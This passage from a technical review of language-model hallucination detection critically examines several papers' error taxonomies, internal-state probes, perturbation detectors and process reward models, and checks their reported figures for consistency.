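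They represent every answer as a point in a space where distance stands for difference in meaning. Let $u^*$ be the correct answer, $u$ one answer sampled from the model, and $\bar u$ the average of all the answers the model might give, weighted by their probabilities. The direct route between two points is never longer than a detour through a third, so

$$\lVert u^* - u \rVert \;\le\; \underbrace{\lVert u^* - \bar u \rVert}_{\text{data-driven}} \;+\; \underbrace{\lVert u - \bar u \rVert}_{\text{reasoning-driven}}.$$

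The data-driven term is the distance of the average answer from the truth, and the reasoning-driven term is the distance of one answer from the average. Neither definition refers to facts or logic. In their proof, Zeng and colleagues call this a "bias-variance decomposition", the standard statistical name for separating systematic from variable error, which describes the two terms better than "data-driven" and "reasoning-driven" do.

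Numerical answers show the difference if each number is treated as a point on a line. In the GSM8K problem about dog food, the correct total is 147 kilograms. Suppose a model forgets the number of dogs every time and always answers 56. Its average answer is 56, so the data-driven term is 91 and the reasoning-driven term is 0, although the mistake is purely one of reasoning. Suppose another model half remembers when *The Guns of Navarone* came out and answers 1960 half the time and 1962 the other half. Its average answer is 1961, the correct year, so the data-driven term is 0 and the whole error counts as reasoning-driven, although the model did no reasoning. The two terms therefore roughly separate stable errors from unstable ones.

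Zeng and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the reasoning-driven term, and this limit grows exponentially with the length of the answer. They illustrate this with an arithmetic problem in which John saves $3 a day for four weeks and then spends $12 on a toy, leaving him $72. The model misreads four weeks as 40 days, multiplies 3 by 40 to get 120, and ends with $108. In their account, the data-driven signal rises slightly at the misreading, and the reasoning-driven signal then dominates as the model carries the number forward. But the misreading is the only mistake, since every later step is valid.

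When Zeng and colleagues count actual errors, they go back to sorting them by content. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, they report 1,985 wrong answers, of which 1,946 were reasoning errors (98.1%) and 19 were factual (1.9%). These counts add up to 1,965, 20 short of the reported total. The "19" may be a misprint for 39, which would give the right total and shares of 98.0% and 2.0%. Either way, reasoning errors make up about 98% or more. On Natural, a benchmark of written instructions, they attribute 88.9% of 3,499 errors to logic. These figures support the claim that models make different kinds of mistakes on different benchmarks. They don't measure the shares of systematic and variable error, because a model may repeat a logical mistake every time or make it only once.

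A detector in use has no access to the correct answer, so it cannot compute the data-driven term. HalluGuard, a detector that Zeng and colleagues built on this theory and that outscored their baselines, samples ten answers and forms a matrix $K$ from the model's internal representations of them. It uses the determinant of $K$ as a proxy for the data-driven term and $\log\sigma_{\max} - \log\kappa^2$ as a proxy for the reasoning-driven term. Here $\sigma_{\max}$ is the most that one step of generation can amplify a small disturbance, and $\kappa$ is the ratio of $K$'s largest eigenvalue to its smallest. The table gives the correlations that Zeng and colleagues report between these quantities and three benchmarks, including SQuAD, a reading comprehension test.

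| Stand-in for | SQuAD | MATH-500 | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-driven term | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Reasoning-driven term | 0.39 | 0.88 | 0.67 |

The contrast between SQuAD and MATH-500 is what we would expect if the two benchmarks contained different mixtures of errors. TruthfulQA fits this view less well. A model is likely to repeat popular misconceptions, so its errors on this benchmark should be almost entirely systematic, yet the reasoning-driven quantity has the slightly higher correlation. The comparison is also hard to interpret because Zeng and colleagues do not define exactly what they correlated each quantity with.

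It is also doubtful that the determinant measures distance from the truth. It approaches zero when the ten answers have nearly the same internal representation, whether they are all right or all wrong, so it responds to variation among the answers, as the other quantity does. The theory does not establish whether a larger determinant should indicate more or less data-driven error. In the main text, the limit on that error falls as the determinant grows, but in the appendix it rises.

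The classification also doesn't help a user choose a detector. The same detector can fit either category, so its category can't predict where it will do well. In their introduction, Zeng and colleagues list SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated answers, as a method for data-driven hallucinations, and perplexity as one for reasoning-driven hallucinations. In the next section, they reverse the two. Both placements are defensible, since a poorly remembered fact and an uncertain calculation can each lower the model's probabilities and make its answers vary.

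### Four ways for an answer to go wrong

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) offers a finer classification, based on a theory of how a model chooses between competing associations. It calls the cues in a prompt "keys". In one example, a person wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking. They have evidently learned that people walk short distances, and the phrase "50 meters" outweighs "car wash", even though the person needs to bring the car.

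Hu and colleagues tested whether models make such mistakes even when they have the relevant knowledge. They wrote 2,925 questions about which of two similar scientists fits a description, where a fact rules out one of them. The error rate ranged from 2.50% to 37.23% across eight configurations of models from the GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek families. The models made many of these errors even though they answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts one at a time.

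Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, turned this theory into four regimes of error. For a prompt $x$, the probability of an answer $y$ is

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_k P(k \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, k).$$

The first factor is the weight the model gives key $k$, and the second is the probability of the answer if that key is selected. If a model gave "50 meters" a weight of 0.7 and "car wash" 0.3, and each key always led to its own answer, it would recommend walking 70% of the time. In the table, $k_r$ is the key that should decide the question, $k_w$ is a misleading one, and $y_r$ and $y_w$ are the right and wrong answers.

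| Regime | What goes wrong | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge deficit | The right key does not settle the answer | $P(y_r \mid x, k_r) \approx P(y_w \mid x, k_r)$ |
| Wrong knowledge | The right key leads to the wrong answer | $P(y_w \mid x, k_r) \gg P(y_r \mid x, k_r)$ |
| Context distraction | The model has the knowledge, but a misleading key outweighs the right one | $P(y_r \mid x, k_r) \approx 1$ and $P(k_w \mid x) > P(k_r \mid x)$ |
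| Unstable inference | Several keys or lines of reasoning have similar weight | $P(k_i \mid x) \approx P(k_j \mid x)$ |

Tong and colleagues expect a different detector to suit each regime. If the model is confident in a false claim, its repeated answers will agree, so a detector needs outside evidence. Sampling and hidden states should reveal unstable inference and missing knowledge, because the model is uncertain in both cases. For context distraction, they propose removing parts of the prompt to see which ones the answer depends on.

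Proponents of this view have some experimental evidence that misleading keys play a role. They trained three small models further on sentences about invented people, varying how often a fact appeared with one person rather than another. The more often a fact had appeared with a person in training, the more the model later favoured that person when a question mentioned the fact, even though the prompt said the fact applied to both candidates. The effect was much larger in Ministral than in Llama, but it went in the same direction in all three models and in every repetition.

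### How Tong and colleagues sorted the errors

The regimes refer to theoretical probabilities that nobody can observe directly, so Tong and colleagues sorted errors by behaviour. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly, sampled six more answers to each, and separately tested whether the model had the knowledge each question required.

For TriviaQA, the original prompt contained the question and a document. The knowledge test removed the document and compared the probabilities that the model gave to the right answer and to one wrong alternative. An error counted as wrong knowledge if the right answer's share of their combined probability was below 0.25, and as a knowledge deficit if it was between 0.25 and 0.75. Above 0.75, the model was assumed to know the answer, and the error's class depended on how many of the six samples were wrong. Five or six wrong samples meant context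 distraction, and two to four meant unstable inference. Errors with one or none stayed unclassified.

For GSM8K, Tong and colleagues used a different test, in which they took the calculations from the reference solution, removed the results and the story, and had the model complete the calculations six times. The model passed if it reached the right final number at least four times, and they then applied the same rule to its six answers to the original problem. If it failed the calculation test, they recorded wrong knowledge when at least five attempts gave the same wrong number, and a knowledge deficit otherwise.

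| Regime | TriviaQA (500 errors) | GSM8K (471 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong knowledge | 47.60% | 7.20% |
| Knowledge deficit | 37.40% | 21.00% |
| Context distraction | 11.20% | 47.10% |
| Unstable inference | 2.40% | 20.00% |
| Unclassified | 1.40% | 4.70% |

False or missing knowledge accounts for 85% of the TriviaQA errors and 28% of the GSM8K errors, a large difference in a plausible direction. Tong and colleagues warn, however, that the shares are not strictly comparable because the knowledge tests differ. The GSM8K test reveals the solution method. For the dog-food problem, it would supply calculations such as 3 × 5 and 2 × 3, so the model would only have to do the arithmetic. A model that always fails to count the dogs would pass, and its error would be classified as context distraction even though no phrase in the problem distracted it. The 47.10% share for context distraction therefore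 probably includes many ordinary failures to plan a solution.

Errors that vary from sample to sample can also receive labels other than unstable inference, so the figures for that category are not the shares of unstable errors. The six samples affect the label only if the model passes the knowledge test, so a varying error can count as a knowledge deficit. The context distraction label depends on how many of the six answers are wrong, not on whether they agree, so six attempts at a GSM8K problem could produce six different wrong numbers and still get that label. This may be why SelfCheckGPT reached an AUROC of 79.0% on GSM8K, close to the best result there, even though unstable inference accounts for only a fifth of the errors.

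Tong and colleagues did not test TruthfulQA. Many of its misconceptions would presumably count as wrong knowledge, but the formula can't be applied without a measured share. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about the reversal that Song and colleagues found between TruthfulQA and GSM8K.

### Detecting errors by removing keywords

The detector that Tong and colleagues designed for context distraction needs two candidate answers, the one the model chose, $y_c$, and an alternative, $y_a$. It starts with the margin between them,

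$$m(x) = \ell(y_c \mid x) - \ell(y_a \mid x),$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. It then divides the prompt into two-word spans and neutralizes them one at a time, by replacing the numbers that represent the words with the average for the model's whole vocabulary. The change in the margin shows how strongly the span supported the chosen answer. Finally, the detector deletes the most influential span and repeats the process on what is left.

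If a misleading phrase caused a wrong answer, removing the phrase should lead the model to the right one. In one example from Tong and colleagues, the model ranked Peter Higgs above Stephen Hawking, the correct answer, by a margin of 0.67. Without the phrase "received an honorary doctorate", it ranked Hawking higher by 0.33. Removing a genuine clue behind a correct answer should instead bring the margin close to zero. When they removed a phrase about a prize from a question whose answer was Shinya Yamanaka, his margin dropped from 1.63 to 0.01.

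They also tried this on 91 wrong answers for which they had found one phrase supporting each candidate answer. Neutralizing the phrase behind the wrong answer raised the frequency of the right one from 37.9% to 52.4%, while neutralizing a random phrase of the same length left it at 38.0%. So misleading phrases cause some errors, at least among questions chosen because they contained such phrases.

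A classifier takes the measurements as 127 numbers and predicts whether the answer is right. Of these numbers, 80 come from hidden states, so the method is partly an internal-state detector. The table compares its AUROC, in per cent, with that of other detectors on answers from Llama 3.1 8B. The Aiersilan-style probe is a classifier trained on activations from a middle layer, and ICR Probe reads how the activations change between layers. MiniCheck is a fact-checking model that estimates how well a document supports a claim. The contrastive version subtracts the support for the alternative answer.

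| Detector | Main input | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword perturbation | Response to removing words | 94.9 | 74.7 |
| Aiersilan-style probe | Hidden states | 87.3 | 80.6 |
| SAPLMA | Hidden states | 84.0 | 71.9 |
| ICR Probe | Hidden states | 72.6 | 70.7 |
| MiniCheck, contrastive | Documents | 82.3 | 50.6 |

With Llama, perturbation beat the Aiersilan-style probe by 7.6 points on TriviaQA and lost to it by 5.9 on GSM8K, but this trade-off is fragile. In two further comparisons that divided the GSM8K data differently, the probe's lead with Llama shrank to 1.4 and 0.4 points. When Tong and colleagues had Mistral and Qwen models process the same GSM8K answers, perturbation led by between 0.1 and 5.1 points. Perturbation also won on TriviaQA with all three models, so the trade-off appeared only with Llama.

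MiniCheck's results fit the theory on GSM8K, where wrong knowledge is rare and MiniCheck did no better than guessing. They don't fit it on TriviaQA, where wrong knowledge is the largest category and outside evidence should help most, because MiniCheck scored below perturbation and two of the three hidden-state probes. The mix of error types doesn't explain that low score, though poor documents might.

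Perturbation's score of 94.9% on TriviaQA is the hardest result to reconcile with the theory. Tong and colleagues designed the method for context distraction, which makes up only 11.2% of the errors there. Even if the detector ranked all of those errors above every right answer, the mixture formula implies that it must have averaged about 94.3% on the other errors.

The GSM8K result makes the conflict sharper. If the detector had the same AUROC for a given regime on both benchmarks, and did no worse than guessing on unstable and unclassified errors, then to get its two overall scores it would need to detect errors from wrong or missing knowledge almost perfectly and have an AUROC of at most about 73% on context distraction. Tong and colleagues predict the reverse. The calculation is approximate, because the Llama answers in the TriviaQA comparison included only 482 wrong ones, so at least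 some of the 500 errors that Tong and colleagues sorted must have come from another batch. But even if the share of context distraction were nearly twice as high, the detector would still need an AUROC of more than 93% on the rest.

A more likely cause is how Tong and colleagues set up the two tests. On TriviaQA, they gave the model the reference answer and a prepared wrong answer and had it pick one, so the detector always compared a right answer with a wrong one. On GSM8K, the model wrote its own solution and another language model supplied the alternative without access to the reference answer, so when the model's solution was wrong, the alternative could be wrong too. Tong and colleagues also trained a version of the detector that uses no alternative answer. With Llama, the score fell from 96.5% to 89.6% on an earlier batch of TriviaQA answers and rose from 74.3% to 75.4% on GSM8K. The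 gap between the benchmarks narrowed from 22 points to 14, so the alternative answer accounted for more than a third of it.

The best evidence for the mixture view is a comparison within one benchmark, ScientistQA, which consists of questions about pairs of scientists. Tong and colleagues had checked that the model knew the relevant facts for a subset of these questions. Restricting the test to this subset cut the share of knowledge deficits from 42.95% to 14.57% and raised the share of context distraction from 34.71% to 56.95%. Perturbation improved from 79.4% to 91.0%, while the simpler version of MiniCheck, which checks only the model's answer against the scientists' biographies, fell from 80.9% to 71.7%. The ranking reversed even though the model and question format stayed the same, and perturbation did better on the subset with more context distraction, as expected under the mixture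 view. MiniCheck led by only 1.5 points on the full set, but the gap between the two detectors shifted by almost 21 points in perturbation's favor.

Even in this comparison, more than the mixture changed. The subset also has different right answers, and Tong and colleagues trained a separate perturbation classifier for each set, whereas the formula assumes a fixed detector. A cleaner test would freeze both detectors, sort the errors on each benchmark by the same rules, and compare each detector's AUROC within each regime. Tong and colleagues report AUROC only for whole sets of questions, so it is unclear how much of perturbation's improvement came from the new mixture and how much from training on it.

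## The view that trained detectors learn the task they were trained on

Perturbation may have done better on the ScientistQA subset partly because Tong and colleagues trained its classifier on that subset. A trained detector uses whatever separates right answers from wrong ones in its training data, and that difference may not exist in another task. Suppose a model mostly gets trivia questions about famous people right and questions about obscure people wrong. A detector trained on those answers can do well by responding to obscure names. School mathematics problems are about familiar things such as clips, dogs and savings accounts, so a model's errors on them have other causes, and the same detector would have no obscure names to respond to.

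If this view is right, two detectors can rank in opposite orders on factual and mathematical benchmarks because they learned different tasks, even if they read the same input. V-STaR, for example, learned from GSM8K's own training problems. One can test the view by checking whether a detector trained on one set of facts works on other sets of facts but fails on mathematics, and whether training the same kind of detector on mathematics restores its performance there.

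### A probe trained on trivia

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) ran the first half of this test on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded one layer's activations at the last token of each question, before the model wrote anything, then let the model respond and checked its answer.

Their probe is about as simple as a probe can be. Let $\mu_{\text{right}}$ be the average of the activations for questions the model went on to answer correctly, and $\mu_{\text{wrong}}$ the average for the rest. The probe is the direction from one average to the other, $w = \mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}}$. A new question with activations $h$ gets the score

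$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h - \mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert}, \qquad \mu = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_{\text{right}} + \mu_{\text{wrong}}).$$

This measures how far the question lies from the midpoint towards the "right" side. For example, if each question had two activations and the averages were (4, 3) and (1, −1), then $w$ would be (3, 4), its length would be 5, and the midpoint would be (2.5, 1). A question at (5.5, 5) would score (3 × 3 + 4 × 4) / 5 = 5, a forecast of success. A question at (1, 0) would score −1.7, a forecast of failure. Any average difference between the two groups becomes part of $w$, even if it has little to do with knowing the answer.

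Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained the probe on TriviaQA and tested it, unchanged, on five other question sets. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC among the six models, in per cent.

| Test set | Example | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Name of the four holy books of the Hindu religion | 73.4–82.6 |
| Notable people | Year of Thabo Mbeki's birth | 68.0–82.5 |
| Cities | Country in which Hungerford lies | 73.2–88.0 |
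| Olympic medals | Winner of the men's team gymnastics in 1948 | 58.6–77.0 |
| One-step arithmetic | 5 plus 2 | 78.2–85.8 |
| GSM8K | Natalia's clips | 49.9–60.1 |

The probe performed as well when trained on 2,560 trivia questions as on all 48,540, and its AUROC on GSM8K stayed near chance at every training set size. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that a model represents "factual correctness" and "arithmetic correctness" along different directions.

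Their own arithmetic results make that description doubtful. The probe was trained only on trivia, yet for every model it predicted success on arithmetic better than on questions about Olympic medals. It may have picked up how hard a problem looks, since the problems range from 5 plus 2 to 531 times 955. Still, what it learned from trivia carried over to arithmetic, though it failed on word problems that need several steps.

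The version of GSM8K was also unusual. The prompt asked for a number in a box, and its examples showed only the number, without the steps. The models solved only 10.7 to 44.3% of the problems. The probe was therefore predicting whether a model could solve multi-step problems without writing out the steps, which is not how people normally use these models or run this benchmark.

Some of the shortfall comes from the choice of layer. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues picked the layer that worked best on TriviaQA, which in Llama 3.3 70B was layer 76 of 80. The AUROC on GSM8K was 49.9% at that layer but 62.5% at layer 32. With Qwen 2.5 7B, a better layer raised the score from 60.2% to 67.8%. These higher scores are optimistic because the layers were chosen by their results on GSM8K. With Llama 3.1 8B, even the best layer gave only 54.8%.

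The activations do contain some information about success on GSM8K. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained the probe on GSM8K itself, it predicted success or failure with 65 to 67% accuracy, compared with about 50% for the probe trained on TriviaQA. These figures presumably give right and wrong answers equal weight, because always predicting failure would otherwise have scored between 56 and 89%.

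Probes also transferred unevenly between the factual sets. The directions learned from the smaller sets were mostly at right angles, although those for cities and notable people were closer together. A probe trained on one narrow set sometimes failed on another, even when both covered simple facts. This supports the view that probes learn the task they were trained on, but weakens the idea that a single boundary separates facts from mathematics.

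Forecasting success also differs from judging a finished answer. If a model answers the dog-food problem once with 56 and once with 147, this probe gives both answers the same score, because it takes only the question as input. Its AUROC therefore comes entirely from differences between questions. A probe that is given the finished solution has more information, and it might transfer better or worse.

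### What the question gives away

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, asked where such forecasts come from. A model might have private information about whether it can recall a fact, or it might be judging only how hard the question looks, in which case any model that read the question could make the same forecast.

To separate these possibilities, they trained probes to predict whether one model would answer a question correctly, using activations from either that model or another model that had read the same question. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. Three datasets tested facts (TriviaQA, Mintaka and HotpotQA) and two tested mathematics (MATH, a set of competition problems, and GSM1K, a newer set in the style of GSM8K). Unlike Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, they let the models write out their working on the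 mathematical problems.

At first, a model's own activations gave little or no advantage on either kind of question. But any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a sign in Gemma's activations that Gemma could recall a fact also predicted that Llama could. Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

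On these questions, a model's own activations were better in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. The advantage was small, closing about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score. It began roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network and grew towards the last layers, as one would expect if it reflected the model's attempt to retrieve a particular fact. On mathematics there was no consistent advantage at any depth, and on GSM1K the outside probes were usually better. The GSM1K comparison is less reliable because each pair of models disagreed on only 142 to 216 problems.

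A probe trained on trivia may therefore learn partly from a trace of memory retrieval that a word problem doesn't produce. But probes worked nearly as well with another model's activations, so they must have relied mostly on information visible in the question, and the retrieval trace is too weak to explain the failure on GSM8K.

Another of their experiments indicates what that was. They reduced each question to its names and nouns, placed these in a sentence of the form "This text discusses …", and trained the probes on the model's activations for that sentence. The probes kept about 75% of their advantage over guessing on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, and 54% on Mintaka. They kept none of it on GSM1K, where their AUROC was about 49%. Knowing that a problem mentions a savings account and $50 does not help predict whether a model will solve it.

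On MATH, the names and nouns preserved 76% of the advantage, probably because words such as "eigenvalue" and "asymptote" identify harder topics. The results therefore do not fit a division between facts and mathematics. A probe can use vocabulary to predict success wherever vocabulary varies with difficulty, which it hardly does in school word problems. This is a plausible reason for the failed transfer to GSM8K, but Ashuach and colleagues did not demonstrate it directly, since they did not train on one dataset and test on another.

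### Probes trained on mathematics

The best evidence for the second half of the prediction comes from *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Reasoning models often reach an answer, write "wait" or "alternatively", and try again. Zhang and colleagues split the models' texts at such words, so that each piece ended in an intermediate answer, and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash compare each answer with the correct one. They then trained a small classifier on the last layer's activations at the end of each piece. The classifier could have one hidden layer, but in many cases a version without one, which is a linear probe, did as well.

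They used GSM8K, MATH, problems from the AIME mathematics competition, and KnowLogic, a set of multiple-choice logic puzzles. The table shows the AUROC, in per cent, when they trained the probe on one dataset and tested it on another. The models whose names begin with R1 were trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, and QwQ-32B is a reasoning model from Alibaba.

| Model | GSM8K to MATH | MATH to GSM8K | GSM8K to KnowLogic | KnowLogic to GSM8K |
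|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 90 | 82 | 62 | 67 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 86 | 86 | 60 | 81 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 80 | 83 | 56 | 77 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 87 | 89 | 73 | 83 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 88 | 87 | 62 | 84 |
| QwQ-32B | 74 | 55 | 61 | 61 |

For five of the six models, probes transferred between school problems and competition problems with an AUROC of 80% or more. A model's activations can therefore contain information about whether a mathematical answer is right, and the low GSM8K scores in *No Answer Needed* do not show that this information is absent. Zhang and colleagues trained their probes on mathematics and read the activations after an answer had appeared, from models that had written out their reasoning. Any of these differences from *No Answer Needed* could explain the better results.

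The type of model probably matters a good deal. A probe that Zhang and colleagues trained on MATH solutions from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, performed much worse than the probe for the reasoning model derived from Llama 3.1 8B. Their findings may therefore not apply to ordinary chat models, which are the source of much of the evidence for the trade-off.

A probe trained on GSM8K did poorly on the logic puzzles in KnowLogic, although both tasks are logic-intensive. With R1-Distill-Llama-8B, poor transfer explains only part of this, since even a probe trained on KnowLogic scored just 67%. Zhang and colleagues chart each model's within-dataset scores separately, but their transfer tables repeat the scores of R1-Distill-Llama-8B (82% for GSM8K, 84% for MATH and 67% for KnowLogic) for all six models. This looks like a copying error, so the gains and losses listed in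 those tables are unreliable for the other five models. The transfer scores differ from model to model and appear unaffected.

They did not try their probes on factual questions, so their results cannot settle whether a detector trained on mathematics would fail on trivia.

### Keeping shortcuts out of the training data

If probes fail to transfer because they learn accidental features of their training data, removing those features should help. Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, using three small models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. They were concerned, for instance, that wrong answers might be longer than right ones or phrased differently.

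They put the word "True" or "False" after each of the model's answers and trained the probe to predict whether that word was accurate. For the question about the 1961 commando film, *The Guns of Navarone* followed by "True" is labeled "accurate", and so is a wrong title followed by "False". The other two combinations are labeled "inaccurate". With equal numbers of all four combinations, neither the length of an answer nor the added word predicts the label on its own.

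All the training data came from TriviaQA. The new probes reached AUROCs of 68 to 74% on HaluEval, another question set, and 57 to 68% on PopQA, which asks about less well-known people and things. Bhandari and colleagues compared them with conventional probes, trained to read correctness directly from the last token of the answer. With Gemma, the conventional probe was slightly better on TriviaQA, at 76.9% against 75.9%. On HaluEval it fell to 65.4%, while the new probe scored 74.5%, and on PopQA the scores were 54.1% and 65.3%. Across the three models and two unfamiliar datasets, the new probe scored higher in five of six comparisons. One would expect a detector that had learned shortcuts to do better on the dataset it was trained on and worse on others.

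However, the labels do not remove every shortcut, because a classifier with hidden layers can combine two features that are useless separately. If wrong answers tend to be long, then a long answer followed by "False" is probably labelled correctly, and the probe could learn that combination without any information about whether the answer is true. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge this. The two kinds of probe also read different tokens, so the labels may not fully explain the improvement.

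A probe can fail after only a small change to the answers it is applied to. Bhandari and colleagues applied the new probes to TriviaQA answers without the added word. The AUROC was still 70% with Gemma, but with Llama and Qwen it was indistinguishable from guessing, even though the questions were still trivia and the model was the same. A probe's failure on mathematics is therefore not necessarily evidence about how mathematics differs from facts. The study did not test mathematics, so it is unknown whether its method would help a trivia probe on GSM8K.

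### A detector trained on documents

The evidence so far concerns probes that read hidden activations, but Shapiro and colleagues tested other kinds of detector on a wider range of tasks. Their benchmark, HUB, regroups existing data into ten task clusters, including mathematics, code, summarization and world knowledge. They trained HALT, the token-probability detector described earlier, on about 60,000 answers from four clusters: chat, question answering, summarization and data-to-text (turning tables of data into prose). HALT-L is the version that uses probabilities from Llama 3.1 8B.

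Shapiro and colleagues compared HALT with LettuceDetect, a text classifier that marks the parts of an answer it classifies as hallucinated. LettuceDetect's training data, RAGTruth, consists of answers that people checked against a source document. To find out how much the training data mattered, Shapiro and colleagues also trained a text classifier of the same type on HALT's data.

Their measure, macro-F1, averages two scores, one for each class of answer. For a class $c$, which is either "right" or "wrong", let $TP_c$ be the number of answers in the class that the detector identifies, $FN_c$ the number it misses, and $FP_c$ the number it puts there by mistake. Then

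$$F_1(c) = \frac{2\,TP_c}{2\,TP_c + FP_c + FN_c}, \qquad \text{macro-}F_1 = \frac{F_1(\text{right}) + F_1(\text{wrong})}{2}.$$

The world-knowledge test has 146 wrong answers and 36 right ones. A detector that flags every answer gets an $F_1$ of 292/328, or 89%, for the wrong class and 0 for the right class, so its macro-F1 is 44.5%. The table compares the three trained detectors with this baseline, calculated the same way for each cluster.

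| Cluster | Flag everything | LettuceDetect | Text classifier, HALT's data | HALT-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-to-text | 39.1 | 83.4 | 60.1 | 72.9 |
| Question answering | 22.7 | 77.3 | 71.0 | 74.1 |
| Summarization | 24.5 | 59.7 | 59.6 | 66.9 |
| Mathematics | 42.0 | 41.8 | 54.1 | 72.7 |
| World knowledge | 44.5 | 44.5 | 52.8 | 76.9 |
| Code generation | 38.1 | 38.1 | 46.2 | 47.7 |

LettuceDetect beats HALT-L by 10.5 points on data-to-text and trails it by 30.9 on mathematics. It works on tasks like those in its training data, where there is a document to compare the answer with. On world-knowledge answers, it scored exactly the same as a detector that flags everything. Those answers are about facts, so the difference between the detectors can't be that LettuceDetect catches factual errors and HALT-L catches logical ones. Without a document, LettuceDetect may treat every claim as unsupported,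 which would explain why it flagged nearly everything in mathematics and code too.

The text classifier trained on HALT's data scored 12 points higher than LettuceDetect on mathematics and 8 points higher on world knowledge, but 23 points lower on data-to-text. Neither classifier had trained on mathematics or world knowledge, so the broader mixture of tasks in HALT's data seems to have helped the HALT-trained classifier on unfamiliar tasks but hurt it on data-to-text.

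HALT-L's results are harder to reconcile with the view that training determines where a detector works. Its training data also contained no mathematics, yet it did as well on mathematics as on data-to-text. This may be because doubtful tokens produce similar patterns of probabilities whatever the subject, whereas doubtful wording varies by subject. One of HALT-L's features measures how sharply the model's uncertainty between its chosen token and the best alternative changes from one token to the next. In support of this explanation, that feature alone scored 67.0% on mathematics, with no training beyond the choice of a threshold. HALT-L did not transfer well to code, though, where it scored 47.7%, well below the 66.7% of another simple measure of uncertainty.

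Shapiro and colleagues attribute HALT-L's lead over the second text classifier to the token probabilities alone, but the two detectors also use different networks. HALT-L is a small recurrent network trained from scratch, while the classifier starts from a language model about 30 times as large. HALT-L was also tuned partly on mathematics, because Shapiro and colleagues chose its settings and threshold using validation data from all ten clusters. That data included 300 mathematical answers, although they came from a different dataset than the test problems.

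The world knowledge scores are uncertain because only 36 of the test answers and 12 of the validation answers are right. Shapiro and colleagues give margins of 5 to 12 points for the smallest clusters, so HALT-L's 32-point lead is probably real, but its size is less clear. The mathematical scores are more reliable because that test has 1,004 answers, 250 of them from GSM8K. On both tests, macro-F1 may make LettuceDetect look worse than it is, because Shapiro and colleagues used one threshold per detector for all ten clusters. LettuceDetect could have scored wrong answers higher than right ones but placed both above the threshold, and its AUROC would then be better than chance.

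A trained detector can depend on the model as well as the task. When Shapiro and colleagues gave HALT-L probabilities from Qwen2.5-7B rather than from Llama, its macro-F1 on all clusters combined fell from 67% to 54%, not far above the 51% they calculate for random verdicts.

### Mathematical step graders in law and biology

Process reward models, which grade the steps of a solution, offer the converse test. They usually learn from mathematical solutions, so on this view they should lose their value in subjects that depend on knowledge. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the one behind HalluGuard) tested several on MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. Llama 3.1 8B wrote step-by-step solutions to up to 150 questions per subject.

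They measured how much a grader improved a vote. In a plain majority vote, the answer that appears most often among 16 attempts wins. In a weighted vote, each attempt counts in proportion to its grade, which is the score of its worst step. For example, three attempts might choose B with grades of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, while two choose C with grades of 0.9 and 0.8. B wins the plain vote by three to two, but C wins the weighted vote by 1.7 to 0.6. The table shows the accuracy of the plain vote and how many points two mathematical graders added to it.

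| Subject | Plain vote, % | Math-Shepherd | Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.40 | +1.73 | +4.80 |
| Physics | 58.53 | +3.34 | +2.94 |
| Chemistry | 58.67 | +1.46 | +2.00 |
| Biology | 75.38 | 0.00 | +0.31 |
| Law | 35.93 | +1.31 | +0.35 |
| History | 49.20 | +0.67 | +0.20 |
| Philosophy | 44.83 | −0.13 | +0.34 |

Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM follows the predicted pattern closely. It helped most in mathematics, somewhat in sciences that use mathematics, and hardly at all elsewhere. Math-Shepherd fits the pattern less well because it helped almost as much in law as in mathematics. Each subject had about 150 questions, so a one-point gain is only one or two questions, and the smaller differences mean little.

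These gains measure detection only indirectly. A grader can change the outcome of a vote only when some but not all attempts reach the right answer, and how often that happens varies by subject. So a gain of 0.35 points in law does not imply an AUROC of 50%.

The most direct evidence for the training view comes from Zeng and colleagues. To test whether training was the cause, they trained a mathematical grader further on about 84,000 solutions from all 14 subjects, using different questions from the test. In law, the new grader, VersaPRM, improved on the majority vote by 7.9%, compared with 1.3% for Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM. VersaPRM might have learned only the format of MMLU-Pro questions, so they also trained one grader on just the mathematical part of the new data and another on the same amount drawn from all subjects. The grader trained on mixed data did better outside mathematics and slightly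 better within it. Since the format and quantity of the data were the same, the variety of subjects must have made the difference.

The base model also mattered. A version built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, gained less from the mixed data than one built on Llama. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's weaker general knowledge. For example, a grader that has never learned a legal rule cannot detect when a step misstates it, however many solutions it was trained on.

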